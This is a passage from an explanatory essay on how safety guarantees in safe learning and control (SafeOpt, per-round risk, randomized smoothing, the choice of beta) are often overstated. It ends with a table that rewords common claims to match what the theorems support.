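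Tokmak and colleagues name their theorem "Per-iteration safety", which accurately describes what it covers. In their list of contributions, they also say that they tuned a real pendulum "without ever incurring a safety violation". This is true of one tuning run, but a reader could easily mistake it for part of the theorem's guarantee.

The theorem allows a 10% risk in each round, with 99.9% confidence over the computer's draws. Over 20 rounds, the union bound on the total risk is 200%, so the theorem doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. To limit that risk to 10%, the designer would have to allow only 0.5% per round and divide the 0.1% failure probability for the draws among the 20 rounds.

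### A guarantee for the wrong quantity

A theorem covers the constraint in its formula, which may not be the one that matters to people near the machine. Fiedler and colleagues describe how SafeOpt, when tuning a controller, can use the performance score itself as the safety measure, so that a setting counts as safe if its score stays above a threshold.

Suppose the engineer scores each run of ten stops by the cart's average clearance from the wall and requires at least 10 cm. If nine stops leave 12 cm and the tenth would have ended 8 cm beyond the wall, the average is still 10 cm. An algorithm could therefore meet this requirement with 99% probability and still let the cart hit the wall. Tokmak and colleagues avoid this problem on their pendulum by calculating the constraints from the largest angles in each run of 1,000 steps, so a single step with too large an angle violates a constraint.

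A claim can also go beyond the theorem when someone puts the wrong probability into a correct formula, for example by treating marginal coverage as the coverage of one particular margin. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) documents a clear case in image classification. Randomized smoothing adds normally distributed noise to many copies of an input and picks the label that most copies receive. A formula then converts the label probabilities into a radius within which no change to the input can change the result.

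Some systems first discard the copies the classifier is unsure about. Suppose they discard nine in ten, and 90% of the rest receive the same label. They report a share of 90%, but the proof requires the share of all copies that were both kept and given that label, which is only 9%.

In an example by Khilji and colleagues, the label changes at a distance of 0.1. The formula gives a radius of 0.19, which is too large, when it uses the probabilities among the kept copies, and exactly 0.1 when it uses the joint probabilities. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes within the supposedly certified radii of a publicly released filter.

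An engineer could make the same mistake with the cart by leaving out every test run in which the planner found no plan. The violation rate among the remaining runs does not measure violations in the excluded runs, and changing the controller also changes which runs remain.

### Claims that match their theorems

A correct statement of a guarantee can be short. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) ends its proof by concluding that the safety measure stays above its threshold for all t "jointly with probability at least 1 − δ". The word "jointly" rules out reading 1 − δ as a per-step probability. The proof also lists its conditions, including a safe set of starting states, a known slope limit and an agent that moves only between certified states.

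Liu and colleagues define a system as safe "with 1 − δ guarantee during t ≤ T", which specifies both the probability and the time span. They criticise earlier methods for covering only single moments. Their theorem requires the planner to find a solution at the start, which they explain can be impossible if the margin is too wide.

LoSBO's safety result involves no probability, and the paper states the conditions it requires: a slope limit, a noise limit and a safe start. Koller and colleagues also state their theorem well and explain how it differs from a per-step guarantee. The only problem is that their experiments use a different β from the one in the theorem.

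### The case for heuristics

Engineers who use β = 2 can reasonably argue that it often works. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that a constant can be a useful heuristic and cite successful applications on real machines. A valid β can also be so conservative that the algorithm never starts exploring. Stenger and colleagues note that small constants often invalidate the guarantees but may still produce useful cautious behaviour.

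Whether this defence succeeds depends on how much harm a violation does. If a robot can fall over without damage, a few falls may be acceptable in exchange for faster learning, and Fiedler and colleagues recommend algorithms designed for that situation. SafeOpt is meant for cases where even one violation does serious harm. In those cases the engineer can't find a good constant by trial and error, because the trials themselves have to be safe. An engineer who picks a constant from experience is doing what Fiedler and colleagues call cautious optimization, and should call it that.

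An engineer can also tune the cart with β = 2, freeze the finished controller and certify it with a test on new runs. That certificate is valid whatever value of β was used during tuning. But it doesn't cover the tuning itself, when SafeOpt relies on β to keep the cart safe.

### How to reword common claims

The first column lists claims like those in papers and engineering reports, applied to the cart where possible. The last column gives wording that the result supports.

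| Common sentence | What the result supports | Correct wording |
|---|---|---|
| "The controller is guaranteed to be safe." | A whole-trajectory guarantee under assumptions | "If g has a norm of at most 1, the noise has light tails and the backup works, then with probability at least 95% over the measurement noise, the cart never crosses the line." |
| "The cart is safe with 95% probability at all times." | A per-step guarantee | "At each step taken separately, the chance of crossing the line is at most 5%. We have no useful limit for a run of 50 steps." |
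| "We test our provably safe algorithm with β = 2." | Nothing at this β | "The theorem requires β = 4.0. We used 2, so it doesn't cover our experiments." |
| "The experiments confirm the guarantee." | A limit from counting failures | "None of 59 independent learning processes contained a violation. With 95% confidence, fewer than 5% of such processes do." |
| "The method guarantees safety throughout learning." | A limit on expected cost | "With probability at least 95%, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. Individual runs may violate the constraint." |
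| "We tuned the pendulum with guaranteed safety." | A guarantee for each round separately | "None of our 20 experiments violated a constraint. The theorem allows a 10% risk in each round, with 99.9% confidence over the computer's draws." |
| "The cart keeps a safe distance with 99% probability." | A limit on an average score | "With probability at least 99%, the average clearance is at least 10 cm in every run. Single stops may still end at the wall." |
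| "Our margin covers 90% of this cart's future runs." | Marginal coverage | "Averaged over possible calibration sets, at least 90% of new runs stay within the margin. The share for this particular margin may be lower." |
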